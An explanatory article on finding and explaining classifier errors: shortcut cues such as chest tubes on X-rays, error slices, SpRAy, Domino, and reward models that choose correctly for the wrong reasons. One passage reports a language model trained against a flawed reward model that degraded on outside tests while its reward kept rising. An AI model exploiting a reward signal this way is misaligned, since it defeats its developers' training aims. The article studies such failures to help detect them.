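# Interpreting a Model's Mistakes Rather Than Its Average Behaviour

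## What does it mean to interpret a model's mistakes?

Developers usually judge a machine-learning model by an average, such as its accuracy over a test set, and most methods for explaining a model also describe what it does on typical inputs. In a smaller body of work, researchers collect the inputs a model gets wrong, look for what they have in common and try to work out why the model fails on them. They hope to find faults that a good average hides, especially cases where the model has been getting right answers for the wrong reason.

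Detecting pneumothorax on chest X-rays is a well-studied example. A pneumothorax is a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest tube. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) tested eight large pretrained image models on detecting the condition. The best, Ark+, reached an AUROC of 0.964 with its pretrained weights frozen and only a final linear layer trained. (AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The researchers then took the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces and split them by whether a chest tube was visible. Ark+ caught 94% of those with a tube but only 48% of those without one, where the other seven models caught between 44% and 58%. Retraining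 all of Ark+ raised its detection rate without a tube only to 59%. Patients without a tube have often not been treated yet, so the model does worst on the patients for whom detection matters most.

### What counts as an error

A classifier h makes a mistake on an input x with reference label y when h(x) ≠ y. If the model outputs a score, someone also has to choose a threshold, and moving it trades missed cases for false alarms.

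A generated answer needs a grader, human or automatic, to compare it with a reference solution, and this gives an apparent error more places to come from. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit 308 answers that six benchmarks had counted against a strong language model. In 194 cases the question or the reference solution was faulty. In 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer: one gave a rope tension as P/(3√6) where the reference had √6P/18, which is the same number. Only 19 were real mistakes by the model. (For two of the benchmarks the team could not count grader errors, so the split is rough.)

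The third setting is the preference judgement. A reward model scores responses, and developers use the scores to train a language model or to select among its outputs. The reward model errs on a pair of responses when it does not give the higher score to the one marked as preferred in the reference. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that some of these references are plainly wrong. One preferred answer about business etiquette in Japan states that women are expected to lead meetings. Other pairs have no stable best answer.

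So in all three settings, an "error" is a disagreement with a reference, and the reference may be wrong. A model can also agree with a wrong reference, which a benchmark counts as a success. Land and Bikel found that one reward model agreed with 78% of the wrong references they had detected, compared with 38% for its peers.

### Slices, error rate and error coverage

An error slice is a group of inputs that share a describable property and on which the model errs more often than average. Small pneumothoraces without a chest tube are one. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, defined two measures for any group C inside a benchmark S. The error rate ER(C) is the share of C that the model misclassifies. The error coverage EC(C) is the share of all errors in S that fall in C. The base error rate, BER, is the error rate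 of the whole benchmark. It follows that

EC(C) = (ER(C) / BER) × (|C| / |S|)

A group can therefore cover many errors either because the model does unusually badly on it or because it is large.

The 595 small pneumothoraces, 138 of them without a tube, make a convenient S. Treating the published medians as plain proportions, Ark+ misses about 71 of the cases without a tube and about 28 of the 457 with one. The base error rate is then 17%. The no-tube slice has an error rate of 52% and an error coverage of 72%, so less than a quarter of the images account for nearly three quarters of the misses. Both measures are needed because a group made up of a single misclassified image has a 100% error rate but almost no coverage, while the whole benchmark has full coverage but, by definition, an average error rate.

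### Attributions, cues and shortcuts

An attribution is a score for how much something contributed to a model's output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes attribution to input features (such as pixels or words), to training examples, and to internal components (such as neurons and layers). Attribution is narrower than explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes feature attribution as splitting a single prediction into per-feature contributions, and warns that most methods measure association relative to a chosen set of reference inputs, not what would happen if someone changed the feature.

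An aggregate explanation, such as mean feature importance, summarises a model's behaviour over all inputs or over a whole class. A plain mean weights every input equally, so if a model is right on 95% of inputs, the ones it gets wrong make up only 5% of the weight.

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the correct label in the data but is not what the task is about. A shortcut is a decision rule, learned by the model, that relies on such a cue. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of sorting photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a model can score well by using the background but then misclassify a landbird beside a lake. Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. If the aim were to classify habitats, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the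 spurious one. Some cues, like this one, exist in the world, while others come from sampling, as when only the waterbird pictures happen to carry a photographer's signature. The chest tube in the opening example is of the first kind, because patients receive tubes after diagnosis. In that dataset, it appears in 74% of the images with a pneumothorax and 11% of those without.

A cue is part of the data, and a shortcut is a particular model's reliance on it, so models may not all rely equally on a strong cue. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the frozen features of another medical model, MedCLIP. They measured an AUROC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. The gap is small, but the way confidence grew through the network's layers still looked to them like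 a drain shortcut.

### Finding, describing and explaining

Finding, describing and explaining a model's failures are separate tasks. Finding them means identifying inputs with a high error rate. Describing them means naming what those inputs have in common. Explaining them means saying why the model gets those inputs wrong. Errors on inputs that share a visible property can have different causes.

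In the X-ray case, the finding that the models miss many small pneumothoraces is well supported, as is the description of the missed ones as mostly lacking a tube. The explanation is harder to establish. Li and colleagues conclude that the models learned to treat the tube as a stand-in for the disease. The difference probably isn't due to pneumothoraces with tubes being easier to see, because the comparison covers only small ones and the models were about equally bad at outlining the collapsed region in both groups. Ark+ scored 0.23 with a tube and 0.28 without, on an overlap measure where 1 is perfect. If the disease were easier to see in the tube images, outlining it should have been easier there too. This is good evidence for a shortcut, but it is indirect, since nobody removed a tube from an image to see whether the prediction changed.

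Researchers often treat finding a coherent group of errors and finding its cause as one step. *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* notes that when chest X-ray classifiers underdiagnose some demographic groups, the gap does not establish a single cause, because prevalence, labels, thresholds, imaging practice and the hospital site may all contribute. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) also treat the two steps as separate problems. They object to tools that take their explanations from a second, unrelated language model, since a fluent caption for a group of errors may have little to do with how the failing model reached its answers.

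### Missed cases and false alarms

A researcher also has to decide which inputs to compare. Grouping by true label puts together all inputs whose correct label is, for example, "goldfish", whatever the model predicted. The errors in that group are false negatives. Grouping by predicted label puts together all inputs the model called a goldfish, and the errors there are false positives. Singla and colleagues run the two analyses separately with their tool Barlow, which learns small decision trees that separate failures from successes. With many classes, each mistake appears in both analyses. For example, a purse that the model calls a backpack is a false negative for "purse" and a false positive for "backpack".

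In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues give two examples that show why the choice matters. For a network that detects cars, their tool Domino found a slice of photographs taken from inside cars, and the network missed the car in most of them. For the second example, they trained a necktie detector on data in which eyeglasses and neckties had a correlation of 0.8. The detector correctly rejected 99.1% of all people without a tie, but only 51.9% of those who also wore glasses. These errors are false alarms, so a search limited to people wearing neckties could not find them.

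The chest-tube result has the same limitation. The subgroup analysis covers only true pneumothoraces, so it counts only misses. A model that takes the tube as a sign of disease should also raise false alarms on images with a tube and no pneumothorax. The data contain 266 such images, but the analysis does not test them.

Four families of method recur in this literature:

- Slice discovery methods search for error slices with no list of suspect properties to start from, typically by clustering inputs according to a neural network's internal representation of them.
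- Error-stratified attribution computes attributions separately for wrong and right predictions and compares the two.
- Failure clustering sorts individual failures into categories, as Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, do by having a language model diagnose each wrong answer and then grouping the diagnoses.
- Internal comparison examines what differs inside a model between the outputs it gets right and the outputs it gets wrong.

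### From reading errors by hand to hidden subgroups

The simplest approach is to look at the errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues tried this on their car detector, which had an AUROC of 99.77% and misclassified 155 of the 50,000 photographs in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Scrolling through 155 pictures is slow, and trends are hard to spot. Several of the apparent errors were cars that the dataset labels as something else.

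*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) points out that a label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that differ in appearance and danger. It uses the term hidden stratification for unrecognised subsets like these, on which a model can perform poorly without much effect on its overall score. The paper tries three ways of measuring the problem. An expert can list the subclasses in advance and label the test data accordingly, but this works only for subclasses the expert thinks of. An expert can also look for patterns in the model's errors, but this depends on the expert's skill and may miss rare groups. The third method uses an algorithm to cluster the data and compares error rates between clusters.

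The chest-drain problem surfaced in the audit, when a radiologist reviewed an existing chest X-ray model's false positives and false negatives and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then labelled which pneumothorax images in the test set showed drains. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. The easier cases dominated the overall score because 80% of the pneumothoraces had drains. When the model predicted a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time if a drain was present and 60% of the time if not.

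Clustering gave mixed results. On the chest images, it recovered something close to what the radiologist had seen: drains appeared in 84% of the low-error cluster and 17% of the high-error one. On a set of bone X-rays, it barely separated the known subclasses.

Later work has repeatedly had to deal with subgroups that nobody recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis (2026)* notes that slicing by metadata cannot reveal problems in the image signal that aren't recorded in clinical logs. Clustering a model's internal representations can also miss problems, because training pushes networks to discard nuisance variation that an auditor may be looking for. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) work around missing records by predicting attributes such as age group or image quality from the image, after calibrating the predictions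 on a small set of images that have those records.

### Errors that are not shortcuts

A model's recorded errors have many causes besides shortcuts, and wrong labels can be the most common. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the failures of 66 classifiers on ImageNet with a fresh human relabelling of the images. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of all images, 28% of those that one standard network misclassified, and 61% of those that all 66 misclassified. A further 26% of this last group had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so another answer might be defensible. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object for which no model named anything present. Studying only the errors that all the models share on this benchmark therefore mostly means studying faulty labels. Benchmarks for large language models have a similar problem. *Do Large Language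 Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that on four of them, including the school-mathematics set GSM8K, faulty questions outnumbered the errors reported for leading models.

Other errors are the model's own but involve no misleading cue. A hip-fracture detector that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined caught 98.1% of fractures overall, but 91.1% of cervical fractures and 90.0% of subtle ones. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total. Too few examples and faint visual signs can explain such gaps. A language model in Ansari and colleagues' audit made a different kind of error. In all four attempts at a physics problem, it found the three numbers it needed but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves.

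The labels that define a slice can also be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues relied on automatically generated drain labels for the X-rays without a pneumothorax. They inspected five images by eye, and three of those marked "no drain" showed a drain. Five images is a tiny sample, but the "no drain" group contains an unknown number of drains, which makes the small gap they measured for MedCLIP hard to interpret.

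## When do errors reveal a shortcut that averages hide?

A shortcut causes errors only on inputs where it gives the wrong answer. If a test set contains few such inputs, a model can rely on the shortcut constantly and the shortcut will cause almost no errors. So whether errors reveal the shortcut depends on the test data as much as on the model.

### When a cue stands out among the errors

Suppose a cue turns up in many of a model's errors. That may only mean that it turns up everywhere. The useful comparison is between how common the cue is among the errors and how common it is overall, and Bayes' rule gives the ratio:

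P(cue | error) / P(cue) = P(error | cue) / P(error)

This equation rearranges the formula for error coverage, with the inputs that contain the cue as the group. So a cue is over-represented among errors only if the model makes errors more often than average when the cue is present. Neither side of the equation measures how strongly the model relies on the cue.

In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 images carry a small tag in one corner. Whenever the tag is present, the model answers "positive", whatever else is in the picture. On the other 9,800 images it does the task properly, with a 5% error rate, and makes 490 errors. Every row of the table below uses the same model, and only the correct labels of the tagged images change.

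| Correct labels of the tagged images | Errors with the tag | All errors | Share of errors with the tag | Share of images with the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 positive, 0 negative | 0 | 490 | 0% | 2% |
| 190 positive, 10 negative | 10 | 500 | 2% | 2% |
| 100 positive, 100 negative | 100 | 590 | 17% | 2% |

If all the tagged images are positive, the model makes no errors on them and looks especially accurate there. If ten are negative, the model errs on 5% of the tagged images and 5% of the rest, so the tag is as common among the errors as in the whole dataset, a ratio of exactly 1. The pooled errors don't reveal that the tag completely determines the model's answer on 200 images. The tag stands out only when the tagged images are evenly split between positive and negative, in which case it appears among the errors at 8.5 times its normal frequency.

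The tag is over-represented among the errors when the model errs more often on tagged images than on untagged ones. This makes accurate models easier to audit. If the model erred on only 1% of the untagged images, the same ten tagged negatives would make up 9% of just 108 errors. If it erred on 20%, they would make up 0.5% of the errors, and an auditor might think the tag helped.

### Why pooling can hide the cue

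In the example with ten tagged negatives, separating false alarms from misses shows a pattern that the pooled errors hide. Suppose 5,000 of the untagged images are negative and 4,800 are positive. The model then raises 260 false alarms, 250 on untagged images and 10 on tagged ones. The tag is on 3.8% of the false alarms but only 0.2% of all negatives, so it is over-represented by a factor of 19. The model also misses 240 positives, none of them tagged, although 3.8% of all positives carry the tag. In the pooled errors, the tag's surplus among the false alarms and its shortage among the misses cancel out.

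The 19-fold difference also depends on comparing the false alarms with other images whose true label is negative. Grouping by predicted label instead, the model answers "positive" 5,010 times, of which 4,750 are right and 260 are wrong. The tag is on 4.0% of the right answers and 3.8% of the wrong ones, so this grouping does not reveal the shortcut. The rates are close because the tag is right 95% of the time, about as often as the model's other grounds for answering "positive". This is a good reason to group by both true and predicted label, as Singla and colleagues do with Barlow.

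### The counter-evidence group

A cue's counter-evidence group is the set of inputs where the cue is present but the correct label is not the one it suggests. For the tag, this group is the ten tagged negatives. A model that follows the tag gets all ten wrong, while a model that does the task properly gets most of them right. Both models get most of the tagged positives right, so you can't tell them apart by their accuracy there.

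A model can also rely on the absence of a cue. If it treats a missing chest drain as a sign of health, the counter-evidence group is pneumothorax cases without drains.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) gave every image a class label and a cue label, which sorts a two-class dataset into four groups. In one version of their data, the cue agrees with the class in 98% of images. The two groups where cue and class agree each hold 49% of the data, and the two counter-evidence groups, where they disagree, each hold 1%.

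### What averaging does to a rare cue

An attribution method that worked perfectly on the invented model would give the tag a score of 1 on the 200 tagged images and 0 on all the others, for a mean of 0.02. A feature that contributes 0.1 on every image would have a mean five times as high. Someone who ranks features by mean score and checks only the top few could therefore miss the tag, even though the means are correct.

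Averaging over only the errors doesn't necessarily reveal the shortcut. With ten tagged negatives, the mean over all 500 errors is also 0.02. The tag shows up only when the negative images are compared with each other, because its mean score is 0.038 on the false alarms and exactly zero on the images the model correctly rejected. Signed scores can also cancel in an average if a feature counts for an answer on some inputs and against it on others.

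However, a common cue can be obvious in an average. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an image classifier that used a copyright tag to recognise horses. About a fifth of the horse images carried the tag, usually at the bottom left. When the researchers averaged the classifier's heatmaps over all the horse images, the bottom and the bottom-left corner lit up. The average for boats lit up along the bottom, where the water is. These cues were common within their class and appeared in roughly the same place each time. A rare cue, or one whose position varied between images, wouldn't stand out in the average in the same way.

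### Right answers for the wrong reason

Researchers often call this behaviour the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. A commission of experts seemed to confirm the ability. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how the psychologist Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse had been reacting to small changes in the questioner's posture.

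Samek and Müller put Hans's success rate at about 90% in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The remaining 10% would not have helped an investigator much, because the cue matched the correct answer whenever the questioner knew it. Pfungst had to create a situation in which the two no longer matched.

Some datasets leave even fewer errors to study. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues on recordings of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. A classifier given only the silent segments distinguished the two groups with nearly 100% accuracy, so it was using something other than what the speakers said. A model trained on the full recordings could use the same signal and make almost no errors on that dataset.

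In such cases, the evidence has to come from the model's correct answers. Researchers have examined these answers by looking at which parts of the input the model used and by checking the reasons it wrote down.

### How SpRAy sorts right answers by strategy

The horse classifier is an early example of the former. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises hand-designed local image features. They tested both on PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection with 20 object classes. On horses, the two had almost the same average precision (a score for how well a model ranks horse images above the rest), with 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network.

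The researchers computed a relevance map for each prediction with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards from the model's output score, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it in proportion to their contributions. The total stays the same at each step, so the pixel scores add up to the output score. The deep network's maps highlighted horses and riders, while some of the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the copyright tag.

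Reading thousands of maps by hand is slow, so the team built a method to sort them, Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It works as follows:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of one class.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size. The team added up the relevance in each cell of a 20 × 20 grid.
3. Link each map to its k most similar maps, with k = log n for n images. This gives a matrix W with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair.
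4. Compute the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian L = D − W, where D is a diagonal matrix holding each map's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate clusters. Real clusters usually touch, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump, called an eigengap. (The team used a normalised version of L so that they could compare classes of different sizes.)
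5. Use the eigenvectors to assign each map to a cluster, then have a person look at the images in each cluster and decide what they have in common.

SpRAy doesn't need errors, because it groups images by what the model appears to have used. For horses, the Fisher vector classifier's relevance maps fell into four clusters. In one, the relevance was on a horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other features of show jumping. The other two contained images with the copyright tag, split into portrait and landscape formats. When the team clustered the raw images or the deep network's maps instead, they found only one well-connected group.

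To check that the tag mattered, the researchers edited it out of a horse image, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, which the classifier then labelled a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the deep network. These edits are stronger evidence than the relevance maps alone, which can be misleading.

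The Bayes identity helps explain why the tag had gone unnoticed for years. Tags were distinctive to horse images, so the test set contained few images on which they could cause false alarms. The misses weren't much more informative, because about 80% of all horse images were untagged. Even if every missed horse had been untagged, untagged images would have been over-represented among the misses by a factor of only 1/0.8, or 1.25. In the chest X-ray audit by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, only 20% of the pneumothoraces lacked a drain, so the corresponding maximum was 5, and a careful reader had a much better chance of spotting the pattern.

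SpRAy's new discovery, in the deep network, is better evidence for the method than the horse tag, which individual heatmaps had already revealed and which was visible in the class average. To make the training images square, the developers had copied the border pixels outwards, which usually produced plain blue bands in pictures of aeroplanes. SpRAy found a cluster of aeroplane images with high relevance on those bands. The team had missed this pattern when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Padding the images with random noise instead lowered the aeroplane score sharply, and padding other images with sky blue raised it. The bands therefore influenced the network's output, although it didn't depend mainly on them.

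The same experiments show that comparing error rates can mislead, because a group of images can have a low error rate due to something they share other than the suspected shortcut. Both models recognised horses more often when there were hurdles in the picture, but according to the relevance maps, only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the hurdles. The deep network's relevance was on the horses themselves, photographed head-on in mid-jump.

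SpRAy has had mixed results since. Delzer and Bender used it to label which images contained a cue, in datasets where the smallest groups had about ten images out of 1,000. It worked almost perfectly on synthetic squares with a bright or dark background. On photographs of faces with a watermark that varied in opacity, only 20% of the 30 unsmiling faces it marked as having the bolder watermark actually had it. When the cue was a person's gender and the task was to recognise blond hair, the researchers got no usable labels, and the images often clustered by background colour instead. Standard clustering algorithms almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender mostly drew the clusters by hand. They also knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have repeated their results. Their groups were unusually small, but ordinary testing is most likely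 to miss a cue when very few images contradict it.

### Reward models with the right choice and the wrong reason

Generative reward models give researchers something that an image classifier doesn't. They write a rationale before choosing between two responses, and a person or another model can check it. (A rationale is not a full record of how the model made its choice. A model might choose well and explain itself badly, or the reverse.)

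*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, both choose the response that human experts preferred. The experts objected, among other things, that the other response leaves out the product's name and exceeds the limit. The o3 model identifies both faults. The reasons o3-mini gives include the better response's use of emoji and its heading, which announces that the ads are under 100 characters. None of the experts' four points appear among o3-mini's reasons, while o3 matches three. The two models had similar accuracy across the whole benchmark, but o3-mini recovered almost 50% fewer of the human reasons. The best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40%. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, since a model can have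 a good reason that the experts didn't write down.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measured how common this is. They define spurious correctness as the share of a model's correct choices whose rationale does not match a reference rationale:

S-Corr = (correct choices with a mismatched rationale) / (all correct choices)

They used three existing benchmarks of paired responses. HelpSteer3 includes written human reviews, and Google's Gemini-3-Pro merged the reviews of each pair into one reference rationale. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference contain only the preferred answer, so Gemini-3-Pro wrote a justification for it. Gemini-3-Pro then picked out the decisive points in each reference and checked whether the reward model had named them. The reward model's rationale counted as a mismatch if it was vague, or if it criticised the tone of a response when the reference pointed to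 an arithmetic error.

The table gives the results for some of the models, in per cent.

| Model | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | S-Corr, HelpSteer3 | S-Corr, RewardBench 2 | S-Corr, PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 36.7 | 62.4 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | 75.1 | 32.9 | 18.3 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5 | 37.9 | 16.2 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-chat | 75.9 | 24.9 | 13.9 | 24.0 |
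| DeepSeek-V3.2-thinking | 77.5 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5-chat | 77.5 | 20.5 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 78.4 | 15.7 | 9.4 | 14.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.4 | 12.4 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Accuracy on HelpSteer3 varies by only about four percentage points among these models, while spurious correctness varies tenfold. RRM-32B, a specialised reward model, picks the wrong response in 25% of the pairs and the right one with a mismatched rationale in another 44%. Studying only its errors would therefore reveal just over a third of its faulty judgements. Lai and colleagues also conclude that models do better when they reason at length before answering. GPT-5 fits that conclusion, but DeepSeek-V3.2 does worse on all three benchmarks in its reasoning mode. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may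 do better still, since the more capable models generally had lower rates of spurious correctness.

The main weakness of these figures is that Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference rationales, judged every model against them and scored best itself, so we can learn little from its own low rates. As an ordinary judge on PPE-Preference, it disagreed with 37% of the preferred answers, so it must have written justifications for many answers it would not have chosen. The researchers compared its verdicts with human ones on 53 HelpSteer3 items and report an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is encouraging, but all 53 rationales came from one model, Qwen3-14B, and from the benchmark whose references are based on human reviews.

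A separate study, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), confirms that the problem is common but gives different rates. It compared models' critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3's validation set, and found correct choices with flawed critiques at rates of 26% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small specialised reward model. The Gemini-2.5-Pro rate is twice that in *R-Align*, so the level clearly depends on how strict the matching is. The study also tested automatic judges on 49 critiques that people had labelled as sound or flawed. The best judge agreed with the labels 73% of the time without a human critique for comparison, and agreement rose above 90% with one. This suggests that the HelpSteer3 column in the table deserves more weight than the other two.

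A model choosing between two responses can easily be right by luck. If it reliably picks the right response in half the pairs and guesses on the rest, it will be right 75% of the time, and a third of its right answers will be guesses. Mathematics problems have many possible answers, so a wrong argument seldom ends in the right one, and the team found very few such cases on a set of 500 problems. They also found that when a reward model chose the wrong response from a pair, its critique was almost always flawed. A wrong choice in this setting is therefore a good sign of bad reasoning, but most models also reason badly on many pairs they get right.

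Training can reduce a model's errors while making its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B by rewarding correct choices regardless of rationale, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its spurious correctness also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Rewarding only correct choices that came with a matching rationale raised accuracy to 76.3% and cut spurious correctness to 29.2%.

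The rationales also seem to matter when developers train a language model against a reward model. The team trained copies of a small language model against RRM-32B and the original Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies on the three benchmarks differ by less than one percentage point. The copy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the copy trained against RRM-32B got much worse, although its reward kept rising. Across the handful of reward models the team tried, the trained model's later performance correlated at 0.95 with the share of HelpSteer3 pairs on which the reward model made the right choice and gave a matching rationale, but at only 0.37 with accuracy alone. These correlations are only suggestive because the team tried so few reward models, and several were variants of each other.

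If a reward model prefers bulleted lists, its errors will show this only on pairs where the worse response has the list. Those pairs are the counter-evidence group for bullets. In Lai and colleagues' example of the problem, the more empathetic response also has the bullets, so a model that uses only formatting still picks the better response.

### What the test data must contain

Errors can expose a shortcut only if the test set contains members of the counter-evidence group. A random split of the original data often has very few, because it reproduces the correlation the model learned from. If one input in 1,000 belongs to the group, a test set needs about 3,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one.

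One example that contradicts a shortcut is rarely enough to reveal it. Delzer and Bender trained a model to find breast-cancer metastases in tissue images from two hospitals whose images had different colour casts. The colour agreed with the diagnosis in 98% of the images. The model scored 99% on 200 validation images, so it made two errors. The published group averages imply that these were the only two images in one of the two groups where colour and diagnosis disagreed. The other such group also had two images, and the model got both right. The errors did point to the colour shortcut, but two images were too few to establish a pattern. On a test set of 6,800 images, with all four combinations of colour and diagnosis equally common, accuracy fell to 55%, and in the worst group it was 9%.

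The inputs must also be new to the model. The same model had memorised the few exceptions in its training images, so it was 100% accurate in every group there, and searching those images for errors would have found nothing.

The labels also have to be accurate, especially when the group is small. If 1% of the labels in the invented example were wrong, about 100 images would be mislabelled. Most would count as errors, and the ten tagged negatives would be hard to find among them.

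Some natural datasets contain many examples that contradict the shortcut. Delzer and Bender also used 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. The task is to tell an early stage of development from a later one. Later-stage follicles are usually larger, but size isn't a valid criterion, and in 18% of the images it points to the wrong stage. The model was 84.5% accurate on the test images overall and 48.1% accurate in its worst group. An ordinary error analysis has a fair chance of finding this gap.

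If the data contain no counter-evidence, someone has to make it, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did by pasting the copyright tag onto a car. Delzer and Bender tested an automated version called Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which alters each image slightly until the model changes its answer. A person then decides whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training data with its original label, which helps fill the counter-evidence group. This method gave the best average accuracy across groups in six of nine tests, compared with the other correction methods in the study. It needs a judge whose answers don't depend on the cue. In these experiments the judge was another model, trained on data without the correlation, and such data may not exist in practice.

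## How are similar errors grouped automatically?

In the examples so far, someone either spotted a pattern among the errors or already suspected a cue. Slice discovery methods are supposed to work without either, using only a trained classifier and labelled inputs. Most work on images, in three steps. The first turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. The second groups the embeddings, taking into account which images the classifier got wrong. The third describes what the images in each group have in common, which the early methods left to a person.

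*The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) compares a method for grouping errors with the simpler approach of sorting inputs by loss, which is high when a model is confidently wrong, and looking at the worst ones. Both were applied to 20,000 Amazon reviews that a language model had classified as positive or negative. Nearly all the reviews with the highest loss had the wrong label in the dataset. One called a CD a waste of money but had a rating of four or five stars. The grouping method found reviews in Spanish, which the model, trained only on English text, consistently classified as negative.

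The inputs have to be held out from training, because the classifier may have memorised its training examples. A second held-out set helps to check whether a group's high error rate is due to chance. Suppose a classifier has a 10% chance of error on every image, and someone splits 500 images at random into 25 groups of 20. There is about a two-in-three chance that at least one group will have an error rate of 25% or more, but the expected error rate for such a group on fresh images would still be 10%.

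### How Domino works

Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), the tool that found the photographs taken from inside cars, automates all three steps. It embeds everyday images with CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text. CLIP places images and phrases in the same space, so a photograph of a dog ends up near the words "a photo of a dog". CLIP represents specialised images poorly, so for chest X-rays the researchers trained similar networks on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. Domino needs only the audited classifier's predictions, not access to its internal workings.

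The second step fits a mixture model, which assumes that the data come from several overlapping groups and estimates what each group is like. In Domino, each group has a typical embedding with some spread around it (a normal distribution), a distribution of true labels and a distribution of predictions. For images with embeddings zᵢ, true labels yᵢ and predictions ŷᵢ, Domino chooses the groups Sⱼ to maximise

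Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

The fitting alternates between estimating how likely each image is to belong to each group and updating the groups to match.

The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to appearance. With γ = 0, the method clusters images by appearance alone. Eyuboglu and colleagues use γ = 10. Suppose 90% of the images in one group have the label "car", compared with 60% in another. For an image labelled "car", the label favours the first group by a factor of 1.5 when γ = 1, but by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, when γ = 10. A high γ therefore produces groups in which nearly every image has the same label and the same prediction, such as cars that the classifier assigns to another class. If γ is too high, the images in a group may have nothing visible in common, in which case the researchers advise lowering it. They also tried adding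 each image's loss to its embedding as one more number, but the other numbers outweighed it.

Some of the resulting groups contain mostly correct answers. Domino therefore fits 25 groups and keeps those in which labels and predictions differ most, using the score

Σ_c |p̂_c − p_c|

where p_c is the share of the group with label c and p̂_c is the share that the classifier assigns to c. If 95% of a group are cars and a car detector recognises only 20% of the group as cars, the score is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. The score has a blind spot. A group made up half of missed cars and half of false alarms has an error rate of 100% but a score of zero, because half its images are cars and the detector calls half of them cars. The high γ makes such mixed groups unlikely. Domino also starts the fitting from groups that each contain almost entirely one kind of outcome, such as false alarms.

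To describe a group, Domino searches a long list of candidate phrases. For ImageNet, the list consists of "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia. Domino averages the embeddings in the group, subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, and returns the phrase whose embedding has the highest dot product with the result:

argmax_t z_t · (z̄_slice − z̄_class)

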